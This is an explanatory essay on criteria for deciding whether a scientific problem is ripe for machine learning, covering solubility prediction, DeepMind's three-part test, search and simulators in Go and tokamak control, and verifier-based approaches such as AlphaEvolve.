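# Criteria for judging whether a scientific problem is ripe for machine learning

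## What does it mean for a scientific problem to be ripe for machine learning?

A scientific problem is ripe for machine learning when researchers can expect current methods, with the data and other inputs that now exist, to solve it or make major progress on it. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It has predicted the shapes of proteins and the weather days ahead better than methods that specialists had refined for decades, but results in other fields have been more limited.

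Several researchers and laboratories have proposed tests for ripeness. The best known comes from Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with a Google colleague (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he asks for a vast space of possible answers, a clear objective, and plentiful data or a simulator. The idea that a problem can be ripe for solving is much older. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" (quoted in Taylor, 2008, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*). He held that good scientists take on the most important problems they think they can solve.

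### Learning from examples

A chemist may want to know whether a new molecule will dissolve in water, because the body absorbs poorly soluble drugs badly. *Deciphering Molecular and Solvent Effects on Aqueous and Organic Solubility* puts the share of compounds in drug pipelines with low solubility at 70–90%. The chemist's question is too vague for machine learning, since most things dissolve a little. Chemists instead ask for the solubility, which *AqSolDB, a curated reference set of aqueous solubility and 2D descriptors* defines as the maximum amount of a compound that a given volume of water can dissolve at a given temperature and pressure. Because values range over many powers of ten, they write it as a logarithm, in which one unit is a factor of ten.

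A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. To predict a molecule's solubility, a very simple model might score the molecule for size and oiliness, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Training starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's predictions with measured solubilities, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. A neural network does the same with thousands or billions of weights, and can build its own features from a molecule's raw structure.

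For this to work, "the gap" has to be a single number, called the objective, that scores an answer and that training tries to raise or lower. For solubility, the usual choice is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss in log units. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a set of decision trees on this objective, using 176 chemical descriptors such as counts of particular groups of atoms. On a classic collection of 1,128 molecules, their error was 0.46. A simple equation from 2004, one of the baselines (older or simpler methods used for comparison), had an error of 0.98. The typical miss therefore fell from nearly a factor of ten to about a factor of three.

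A low error on molecules from the training table proves little, since a big enough model can memorise the table. The chemist needs a model that generalises, meaning it predicts well on cases that played no part in training. *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* (Attia, Burns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the error can differ between the two on a related problem, solubility in organic solvents. One of the paper's models had an error of 0.22 on the 41,724 measurements used to fit and tune it. On two outside collections of molecules kept out of the training data, its error was 0.83 and 0.95, so its predictions were typically off by a factor of seven to nine.

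They also re-tested an earlier model, which they considered the best in the literature at the time. Its error was 1.43 on the outside collection that shared many molecules with its training data and 2.16 on the one that shared fewer. The second collection is more varied, which accounts for some of the increase. But the new model, whose training data had no overlap with either collection, had an error only 0.12 higher on the second, so most of the earlier model's increase probably comes from the difference in overlap.

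How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it is ripe for machine learning. Ramani and colleagues asked 22 chemists, seven of them professors, to sort molecules into solubility bands in 15 questions. The chemists got 17.9% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The survey is small, but it fits the general picture that a problem can be too hard for expert intuition and still be solvable with decision trees trained on a few thousand measurements.

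### Reward, search, simulators and checkers

Learning from labelled examples requires that somebody has already found a good many of the answers. Where nobody has, there are other routes.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It has no list of right answers to learn from. For example, a program could build a molecule atom by atom and receive a high score at the end if the molecule is highly soluble.

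A search proposes candidates, scores them, and keeps the best, and it need not involve learning. The set of all candidates is the search space. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay by DeepMind staff for policymakers and funders, puts this space at more than 10^60 members for small drug-like molecules. Nobody can check that many, so search is usually combined with learning. The slides of Hassabis's Nobel lecture (2024) describe using a learned model to guide a search according to an objective, with finding the best move in Go and the best molecule in chemical space as two examples. The chemist would use the solubility model to score candidate molecules and search for those that score well.

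The choice of objective matters here, because a search that raises only solubility will end up at something like sugar, which dissolves well but treats no disease. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science unit, describes a broader version of this problem in Kohli (2026), *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. Scientists who work with AI agents that generate hypotheses find that the agents return solutions that break the scientists' unwritten assumptions.

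Reward and search both need a source of scores. One source is a simulator, a program that imitates a system closely enough to generate training data or test candidates. DeepMind used one in its work on nuclear fusion, where experiments on hot plasma are scarce and costly. Griffin and colleagues credit a fast, accurate new simulator, built by a Swiss partner institute, with getting the team past its shortage of data. DeepMind's program could then practise controlling the plasma's shape by trial and reward in simulation. Solubility also has a simulator of sorts, since Attia and colleagues note that chemists can now calculate the behaviour of organic crystals directly from quantum mechanics, but the calculations take too much computing for routine use.

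The other source is a checker, any procedure that establishes whether, or how well, a proposed answer works. In mathematics the checker can be a program that verifies each step of a proof, and DeepMind's AlphaProof trained further on every proof that passed such a check. For solubility the checker is a laboratory test, such as shaking the solid with water until no more dissolves and measuring the concentration. This is slower and less certain than checking a proof. Attia and colleagues report that measurements of the same compound in water at the same temperature often differ between laboratories by a factor of three to ten. One cause is that the solid may be a different crystal form from the one the chemist had in mind.

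Noise of this sort sets a floor under any model's measured error. If two laboratories report values a log unit apart for the same molecule, no single prediction can match both. Write x for the molecule, y for its measured solubility and M(x) for the prediction, and the floor is

E[(y − M(x))²] ≥ E[Var(y | x)],

so the average squared error cannot fall below the average spread of measurements for the same molecule. Ramani and colleagues put the floor at 0.6 to 0.8 log units for data pooled from many laboratories, and they regard published errors below it as a sign of faulty data handling. Their own model reached 0.82 on 8,311 pooled molecules, close to the floor. (The collection of 1,128 came from a single source, so the figure does not apply there.) Attia and colleagues ran into the same limit from the other side. On one of their test collections, accuracy stopped improving after about 500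 experiments' worth of training data, and they conclude that the field needs better measurements before anyone can tell whether a new model is an improvement. More data of the same quality would not help. So even for a problem with a clear objective and thousands of examples, the checker can be the thing that gives out.

### Important, ripe, useful

People often treat three judgements about a problem as one: that it is important, that machine learning can solve it, and that the solution would be useful science. One of these can easily be true of a problem when another is not.

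The mathematician Richard Hamming merged the first two on purpose. In a 1986 talk, part of which appears in the online post *The Hamming Question*, he counted time travel, teleportation and antigravity as unimportant problems because nobody had a way to attack them. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important", he said. This is sensible advice for a scientist choosing next year's work, but a bad definition for anyone deciding whether to build a missing data set, because it excludes a problem just when investment might make an attack possible.

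In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon plots problems on separate axes for feasibility and interest. He measures feasibility by expected time to completion and interest by expected gain in knowledge, then rules out any problem that another problem beats on both. The remaining problems offer different trade-offs between feasibility and interest.

DeepMind judges a problem's importance by whether it is a "root node". Hassabis pictures all knowledge as a tree and looks for problems near the root, whose solution would open whole new branches of research. He says predicting protein structure was one because it led on to drug discovery and the study of disease. The term, now widely used, describes how important a problem is and not whether AI can solve it. Griffin and colleagues describe a team that asks first whether a problem is significant enough and then,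 separately, whether AI suits it. Hassabis, talking to Manyika, takes the questions in the opposite order. Either order works if each question is answered separately. The nature of time and of gravity, which Hassabis names among the deepest open questions, must be as near the root as anything, but by his own account they have seen little progress in fifty years. Predicting water solubility is reasonably ripe and matters a good deal to drug makers, but even a perfect predictor would probably open no new branch of chemistry.

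An important problem stays important even when it is not yet ripe for machine learning. Griffin and colleagues write that a problem often suits AI in principle but lacks the necessary inputs, and has to be "stored for later".

Solubility prediction has struggled most with usefulness. In *Will we ever be able to accurately predict solubility?*, Llompart, Minoletti and colleagues (2024) tested recently published models, many with good scores, on a newly cleaned collection of data. The models did poorly, and the team judged some of the best unready for public use, partly because the developers had not defined which kinds of molecule their models covered. Similarly, Kohli writes that DeepMind's first AlphaFold led the field of protein structure prediction in 2018 but was still not accurate enough to be scientifically useful.

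A model's usefulness depends on the decision at hand as well as on the size of its error. Attia and colleagues' model mispredicted the solubility of anthraquinone in three solvents by 1.2 to 1.8 log units, a factor of 16 to 63, yet it ranked the solvents in the right order. A chemist could have used it to pick a solvent but not to calculate a dose. The predictions would have done little to explain why anthraquinone dissolves as it does. Griffin and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which scientists named reliance on pattern matching at the expense of understanding as the biggest risk of using AI in research.

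### Ripe for which kind of model?

So far, "a model" has meant a specialised model, which researchers train for a single scientific task. Since the early 2020s, they have also been able to use general pretrained models, such as large language models, which have already been trained on a very wide range of text and other data. A chemist can give such a model a question and a few examples instead of training a new one. The two kinds of model need different inputs, so a problem may be ripe for one but not the other.

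In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model when data are scarce. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 60 molecules with measured values, asked it to predict the values for 40 more, and repeated this 15 times with different molecules. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is what always guessing the average would earn, and scores can fall below 0. On water solubility, Astra scored 0.92. The best model pretrained on chemical structures scored −4.66, which suggests that fitting it to so few examples failed. A fairer comparison is with a predictor that was pretrained on tables of data and given standard chemical descriptors, which scored 0.64.

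The water solubility data have been public for two decades, so a general model may have seen the answers in training. To test for this, Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the values among the example molecules. The general models often still predicted well, so they were using something other than the examples. That could be memorised answers, or ordinary chemical knowledge strong enough to outweigh the shuffled examples. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, looked for word-for-word recall in somewhat older models and found no evidence of it. With no examples, the largest models' predictions correlated with measured water solubility at about 0.85 to 0.90, although they did not beat published specialised models.

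A model's size and age matter a lot. In *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026), two much smaller open models did worse on solubility than models built for chemistry. Specialised models also catch up with more data. Ostarkov and colleagues found that, on a quantum property of molecules, the best specialised model nearly matched Astra with 1,000 examples (0.91 against 0.93), and one reached 0.97 with 10,000.

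Solubility prediction became ripe for specialised models when chemists had pooled thousands of measurements, and for general models when the models themselves got good enough, which required nothing from chemists. The second kind of ripeness is harder to foresee from inside a field.

### Who has to judge, and what mistakes cost

A researcher who chooses the wrong problem loses years. Alon warns that projects that look like months of work typically take years, and his laboratory forbids new students and postdocs to commit to a problem in their first three months. How much risk to take also depends on career stage. A beginning graduate student needs an easy problem that gives quick feedback, a postdoc has little time and needs a problem that is both feasible and interesting, and a new head of a laboratory is choosing a field for at least ten years. A student who takes on an unripe problem because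 machine learning is in fashion may finish with no results, though avoiding a ripe problem may let another group solve it first.

A large laboratory can absorb a failed project more easily, but it can take on only a few. In an interview in Lubroth's *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (2026), Kohli says that DeepMind's science unit has taken on roughly two new problems a year, because defining each one properly takes so much work. He looks for problems that the field agrees would be transformative to solve, can eventually be solved, and will not be solved within five to ten years. The unit goes ahead if it thinks the field is wrong about the timing and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time. Only this last condition is about ripeness, and unless the unit knows something about the method that the field does not, it will lose years on a problem whose difficulty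 the field had judged correctly.

If funders reward ripeness alone, money will go to fields that already have data. Lubroth asked Kohli about a *Nature* paper which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrinks by 5%. Kohli answered that this is correlation, that quantitative fields with plenty of data naturally take up the tools first, and that others will follow as they gather data. He may be right, but someone has to pay for gathering it. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years, and Kohli says that nothing of comparable quality or scale yet exists for whole cells. A funder who dismisses such a field as unripe and doesn't pay for measurements can set it back by as long as the measurements take.

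## What does the best-known test ask for, and why should it work?

Hassabis (2024) set out the three-part test on a slide in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. A suitable problem has a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective to optimise against, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". "Combinatorial" means that each candidate answer combines many small choices, so the number of candidates multiplies with each added choice. These are roughly the requirements for a search guided by a learned model, which is DeepMind's usual method.

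The conditions grew out of DeepMind's work on games, above all Go, a board game played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In *Learning from first principles*, a talk he gave after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017, Hassabis said Go had been hard for computers because its search space was far larger than that of chess and because nobody had an easy way to judge who was ahead in a given position.

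The list was complete by April 2022. In the MIT lecture *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, Hassabis (2022) gave a reason for each condition. Brute force cannot cope with a huge space, so learned methods have the most to offer there. A clear measure lets a team see whether it is making progress. Data, a simulator, or ideally both give the model something to learn from. In the Cambridge lecture *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2025) added that the space may have some structure that a neural network can learn. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, Hassabis asks whether a problem can be "described as or converted into" a massive combinatorial space, and accepts a simulator that is "available or learnable".

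Much of this is rephrasing. In the 2022 lecture, Hassabis already spoke of problems that people can consider as search spaces, so he never required a problem to arrive in that form. But the word "converted" goes further, because it means a problem can fail the test as its field states it and pass once somebody restates it. Hassabis also limits the question to today's AI techniques, so a problem that fails now may pass in a few years.

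### How a learned model narrows a search

Write X for the search space and f(x) for the score of a candidate x. The task is to find

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in X,

which is the candidate with the highest score. If X has a thousand members, a computer can score them all and nobody needs machine learning.

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves. Reading ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives

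250^10 ≈ 10^24

lines of play. A computer that checked a million lines a second would need about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Now suppose a model can look at any position and pick out the five moves worth considering. The count falls to

5^10 ≈ 10 million,

or ten seconds' work for the same computer. The model cuts the choices at each move by a factor of 50, and because this saving repeats at every step, the total falls by a factor of about 10^17. This is a good reason to want a combinatorial space and not merely a big one. The multiplication that defeats brute force also makes a moderately good model extremely valuable.

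Ten moves ahead is still far from the end of a game, so the program must also judge unfinished positions. AlphaGo's neural networks proposed plausible moves, which narrowed the search, and estimated each side's chance of winning, which let the search stop before the game ended.

The saving carries a risk, because a search cannot find a line of play if the model has discarded one of its moves. If the model keeps the best move 99% of the time and its misses are independent, the best ten-move line survives with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If it keeps the best move only 90% of the time, that probability drops to 35%. AlphaGo reduced this problem by spending most of its search on the moves its network rated highly without ruling the others out. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the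 edge that decided the game about a hundred moves later. Expert convention forbade playing there so early, so a program restricted to the moves that experts favoured would have missed it.

A better model needs less search. According to estimates in Hassabis's MIT lecture, a chess grandmaster considers a few hundred moves per decision, while a traditional chess engine evaluates tens of millions. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that taught itself chess, falls in between.

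### The missing condition: something to learn

A problem can meet every condition on the Nobel slide and still be hopeless for machine learning. One example is finding the 20-digit code to a safe. There are 10^20 possible codes, the objective is clear because the door either opens or stays shut, and a copy of the lock would be a perfect simulator. But a code with one wrong digit gives the same result as a code with twenty. Each failure rules out only the code tried, so a model trained on a billion failures would guess no better than chance.

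The safe lacks structure, meaning a regular relation between candidates and their scores that lets a model predict one candidate's score from the scores of others. The Cambridge lecture mentions structure only as something that may be present, but structure should probably be a separate condition.

Hassabis told Manyika that most natural things, from the behaviour of a cell to the shape of a mountain, have stable forms that have lasted through time, which suggests a pattern that a network could learn. In his Nobel lecture he went further and conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on a non-quantum computer.

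An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds, so something must steer them. This is good evidence that some structure guides folding, but weaker evidence that a model can learn it from the data biologists have. Most problems lack even this evidence, and researchers find out whether a model can learn them by training one. Hassabis grants that some problems are probably out of reach for any ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

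### What the objective has to do

Training and search both need an objective to separate better answers from worse ones. But a clear objective can still give little help. In Go, everyone agrees on who has won a finished game, but the result comes only at the end. Chess programmers had long estimated who was ahead during a game with rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five points and a knight as three. Go masters judge positions by intuition, which they could not turn into rules a programmer could use.

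DeepMind's solution was to let the program work out its own scoring by playing itself. AlphaGo began with human games, but later versions started from random play and repeated a simple cycle:

1. The current network plays 100,000 games against itself.
2. A new network trains on those games to predict which moves the players choose and who wins.
3. The two networks play a match of about 100 games. If the new one wins at least 55%, it takes over. If not, the old one plays another 100,000 games to give the next challenger more data.

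The program went from random moves to beyond world-champion level in about 17 rounds, within a day. Self-play turned a result known only at the end of the game into an estimate of the outcome from every position.

A clear objective can also reward the wrong thing. Griffin and colleagues describe how DeepMind's weather team found that blurry forecasts could score well. Suppose a storm hits one square of a map, and the objective is the sum of squared errors, with 1 for a storm and 0 for none. A near miss, which puts the storm one square away, is wrong in two squares and has an error of 2. A forecast of no storm has an error of 1. A blurry forecast, with 0.5 in both squares, has an error of only 0.5. Someone who needs to prepare for the storm would much prefer the near miss to the forecast of no storm, but the near miss scores worse.

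The weather team started with a simple score based on a few variables, such as surface temperature, which was enough to guide early progress. Once the model was good, they checked it against more than 1,300 measures and on practical tasks such as predicting cyclone tracks. So the score a team trains on need not capture everything it cares about, as long as the team has other ways to find out what it leaves out.

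### How a simulator can replace data

DeepMind's fusion project shows how far a simulator can make up for missing data. The project used TCV, a tokamak run by the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine whose magnetic coils keep a plasma hotter than the Sun's core away from its walls. Engineers normally control a tokamak with several linked controllers, which need a lot of redesign whenever physicists want a new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network that reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltage on all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

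The search space is large. Even if each voltage could only be high or low, one second of control would allow 2^190,000 sequences, a number with about 57,000 digits. The objective is to match the plasma's current, position and shape to what the physicists request.

Real data are scarce because TCV can hold a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). Running day and night, it would produce less than five minutes of plasma a day, and other groups need the machine too. Degrave and colleagues doubted that records of old experiments were varied enough to use instead, and the records held little or nothing about shapes that nobody had made before. Experimenters also need a good controller to collect data on a difficult plasma, but training a controller on real experiments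 would require that data.

The team trained the network in a simulator instead, running 5,000 copies at once, usually for one to three days. They then used it to control the real machine without further tuning. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. With the same approach, the team held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second, which had never been done on TCV.

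Hassabis asks for an accurate and efficient simulator, but these requirements conflict. The plasma simulator left out the movement of heat inside the plasma, which made it fast enough for training. Plasma simulators still take many hours of computing to model one second of plasma. To compensate for the inaccuracy, the team randomly varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between training runs and hid the values from the network, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. They also added realistic delays and sensor noise, and ended the run with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered a state the simulator was known to model badly. The simulator therefore had to be roughly accurate only for the states in which the network would keep the plasma.

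Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the simulator could be even less accurate. Loosening its numerical tolerance by a factor of 10,000 made training two to three times faster without much effect on control.

Their paper also lists the first controllers' weaknesses, and one concerns the objective. "Match the requested plasma" sounds like one goal but is made up of many, such as current, position and the shape of the boundary. Training needs a single number. With a plain average, the network can neglect one goal and make up for it on the others. Tracey and colleagues therefore weight the components so that the worst one dominates. If each component r has a score from 0 to 1, a version of their formula is

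R = Σ r·e^(−5r) / Σ e^(−5r).

For two components scoring 0.9 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.6, but R is 0.33. Raising the weak component to 0.4 increases R to 0.44, while raising the strong one to 1.0 does not increase R.

Such a formula can still reward the wrong behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of formula in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. They wanted the plasma to start against the inner wall and then detach from it. A network that kept the plasma steady at the wall earned a substantial reward without attempting to detach it, so they added a large bonus for detachment. The plasma then detached in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and stayed detached to the end in 58%. But the bonus made the network follow the other goals less closely, and around the moment of detachment it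 stretched the plasma well beyond the requested shape.

Adishchev and colleagues count demonstrations of magnetic control by reinforcement learning on five tokamaks, so the 2022 result was not an isolated success, but the best way to control a tokamak is still unsettled. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, worked on the same Swiss machine and worried about moving from simulation to reality and protecting the hardware. Their network only calculates which coil currents should produce a requested shape. Conventional controllers then drive the coils and keep the machine within its limits. The three-part test would have correctly identified plasma control as a problem where learning could help, but it gives no guidance on how much of the control to hand over to it.

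The phrase "data and/or a simulator" also makes the two sound more interchangeable than they are, because a simulator has to be built from known laws or from data. The tokamak simulator rests on well-understood physics. Kohli describes a similar case in materials science, where physicists know the laws of quantum chemistry but simulating them takes a lot of computation. DeepMind trained its GNoME model on known materials to approximate the results quickly. Without such laws, researchers have to build the simulator from data. Hassabis said at MIT that this can work even when there is too little data to train the main model directly, because imperfect simulated data are still useful if they contain some signal. But he doubts that anyone will find the equivalent of Newton's laws for a living cell, and researchers with neither laws nor data have no obvious way to build a simulator.

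### What DeepMind's 2024 essay adds

Griffin and colleagues look for much the same features in a problem. They also interviewed scientists and found some practical conditions that are not on the Nobel slide.

One criterion is that a good problem should produce intermediate results. If it is too hard, the team won't get enough signal to make progress. When only a perfect answer scores and a random attempt succeeds once in a billion tries, the program will need about a billion attempts on average before it has anything to learn from. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as good as the player, so roughly half the games are wins. In the tokamak work, people had to provide intermediate signal by hand, by choosing reward formulas that gave some credit for small improvements even when the plasma was far off target. Griffin and colleagues report using intuition and experiment,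 rather than a rule, to set the difficulty.

The method must also be mature enough. The fusion project relied on a reinforcement learning algorithm that had only just come out. The simulator was slow, so the team needed an algorithm that could learn from relatively few runs. With an older algorithm, the problem might well not have been ripe.

This helps explain why DeepMind stores some problems for later. Hassabis first heard about protein folding from a friend while he was a student in the 1990s. He came across it again around 2009 through Foldit, an online game in which players with no training in biology had found real protein structures. He started the AlphaFold project in 2016, almost as soon as he returned from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Over those two decades, the search space and the goal of matching the shape found in the laboratory stayed the same, but the number of known structures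 grew and learning methods improved enormously. Anyone returning to a stored problem should therefore look first at whether the data, simulators and methods have improved.

Judging when a method has matured is harder. Hassabis reasoned that because AlphaGo had imitated the intuition of Go masters, a similar system might imitate whatever the Foldit players were doing. AlphaFold's later success bore him out, but he was arguing by analogy, and others could reasonably have doubted him in 2016.

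### Which conditions are essential?

Hassabis describes the conditions as things DeepMind looks for. He does not say whether a problem must meet all of them, or whether meeting them is enough. Griffin and colleagues introduce their list with "such as", which suggests the list is a rule of thumb.

A huge search space is not strictly necessary. The solubility models in the previous section predict one number for one molecule without searching. Training does search through possible settings of the weights, but if that counted, every machine learning problem would meet the condition. The size of the space is more useful as a sign of whether learning will beat simpler methods. Griffin and colleagues want problems for which AI is both suitable and "additive", and a large space is mostly evidence that AI would be additive.

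Some kind of objective is close to necessary, because a program with no score has nothing to train towards. How clear the objective must be is a matter of degree. The tokamak teams kept revising their rewards for years and still got working controllers. Other researchers would give more weight to how easily someone can check a proposed answer.

Data or a simulator is necessary too, but "lots" has no fixed meaning. Hassabis told Manyika that the roughly 150,000 known protein structures were "just about enough" for AlphaFold. No formula would have given this figure beforehand, because the amount of data a model needs depends on how complicated the pattern is, and nobody knows that until a model has learned it.

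A problem can meet all the conditions and still not be ripe, as the safe example shows. The test would be much stronger if it also required structure, a suitable level of difficulty and a mature method, but researchers can rarely confirm any of these without attempting the problem. They can often find out within days whether a problem has an agreed score and a usable data set, so the test is much quicker for ruling a problem out than for showing that it is ripe.

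## Why do other tests put cheap checking of answers first?

The three-part test concerns what a model needs before it starts work. In 2025, two AI researchers proposed tests that instead begin with how easily someone can check the model's output.

In July, Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this "verifier's law", and added that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Checking and solving can take very different amounts of effort. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

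1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

His reason is that a neural network learns through many small corrections. Fast, parallel checks allow more corrections, and accurate, graded checks put more information into each one. Agreement matters because no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate on a task where people disagree about the right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves this.

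Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches much the same conclusion in his November 2025 post *Verifiability* by asking what an AI can practise. He says that programmers in the 1980s could automate whatever they could specify step by step, and that neural networks can now automate whatever people can verify. To practise, an AI needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). DeepMind's tokamak was too slow to allow many attempts, but its simulator met all three conditions.

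Neither list mentions data. An accurate simulator can often check answers too, so these tests differ from Hassabis's less than they seem to. The difference is clearest in problems such as open questions in geometry, where researchers have no examples of the answer they want and nothing to simulate, only a rule for scoring proposals.

### What a checker adds to an objective and data

In the solubility example, the data cover only the molecules that somebody happened to measure, and the objective compares a model's predictions with those measurements. The laboratory test can score any candidate, including unusual ones found by a search. If a check is fast and gives a graded score, a search can use it directly as the objective. The laboratory test is too slow for that, so chemists train on past measurements and use the test only at the end.

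When answers are easy to check, a model also doesn't need to generalise. Attia and colleagues' solubility model was useful only if it also worked on molecules outside its training data, where its error was much larger. Wei points out that someone attacking a single unsolved problem can overfit to it without harm, because they train on the same problem they want to solve.

Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes this case from another that people often confuse with it. If a coding task comes with its own tests, developers can search directly for a solution that passes them. They usually can't do this for a competition mathematics problem, because no program can check a proposed number without the answer key. Instead, they train a model on many old problems, whose answers are easy to check against their keys, and rely on its skill carrying over to new ones.

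### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, the best-known system that searches for answers to a single problem (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It works on programs that either produce an answer or search for one.

1. A user writes a scoring program and a crude first solution.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far, shows them to a large language model with their scores, and asks for an improvement.
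3. It runs the new program and scores the result.
4. It stores the program with its score and returns to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to pack a fixed number of hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The scoring program has to check that no two hexagons overlap and measure the larger hexagon's side. Scoring a packing doesn't require knowing the best one. AlphaEvolve reduced the larger hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942.

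A call to a language model is slow compared with such a check, so for many problems the team had the model write programs that search for packings instead of the packings themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one call can lead to millions of checks.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post on the system's first year, reports that the system also improved a model that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the model finds a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source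 system built on the same loop, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so much of the performance probably comes from the loop and the checker rather than anything private to Google.

A score is more useful when it shows how close an answer is to being right. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One was to find an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching pairs, which gives two cylinders that nearly touch no more credit than two that are far apart. This is an example of Wei's fifth property. He says that developers can get round a pass-or-fail check by averaging over many examples, but someone with one unsolved problem can't do that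 and needs the score itself to be graded.

### How much speed is worth

Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is right and there is no better method than guessing. Finding a right one then takes 10,000 tries on average, which is under three hours if each check takes one second but about 385 years if each check is a two-week laboratory assay, run one at a time.

A laboratory could run 10,000 assays in parallel and finish in two weeks, which is why Wei lists scalability separately from speed. But it would still complete only 26 rounds a year, which limits how often it can use the results of one round to choose the next. Novikov and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They could use about 100 hours of computing to check each candidate, which is about four days on one machine, so they spread each check over many machines to start the next generation sooner.

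### How much noise costs

Now suppose that the checker passes every right candidate but also wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. Write p for the share of candidates that are right, s for the chance that the checker passes a right one, and f for the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

P(right, given a pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

With p = 0.0001, s = 1 and f = 0.01, this comes to about 1%. Of a million candidates, 100 are right and all of them pass, but so do 9,999 wrong ones. About 99% of the answers that pass are therefore wrong, even though the checker rejects 99% of wrong answers.

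*Odds Law* (2026) measures a checker's value by a likelihood ratio, here s/f = 100. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by that ratio, raising them from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Passing a second check with the same error rate would make the odds about even, and passing a third would raise the probability to about 99%. This holds only if the checks make their mistakes independently, so running the same program twice adds nothing. If the second check is the two-week assay, the laboratory needs about 100 assays for each right candidate. Done one at a time, these would take nearly four years, which is still long but far less than the 385 years needed without the first check.

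Some checkers in use wrongly pass much more than 1% of failed attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) examined the checkers that come with several benchmarks of AI agents doing tasks on websites. These checkers passed more than 20% of failed attempts, judged against a more careful checker built for the paper. A pass from a checker with that error rate can raise the odds that an attempt succeeded by a factor of five at most.

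In a search of this kind, rejecting a good answer usually does less harm than accepting a bad one. If the checker rejects half of the right candidates, the search needs twice as many candidates, which hardly matters at one second each. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers automatically, errs mainly by rejecting good answers on one benchmark of command-line tasks, while the benchmark's official checkers more often accept wrong answers.

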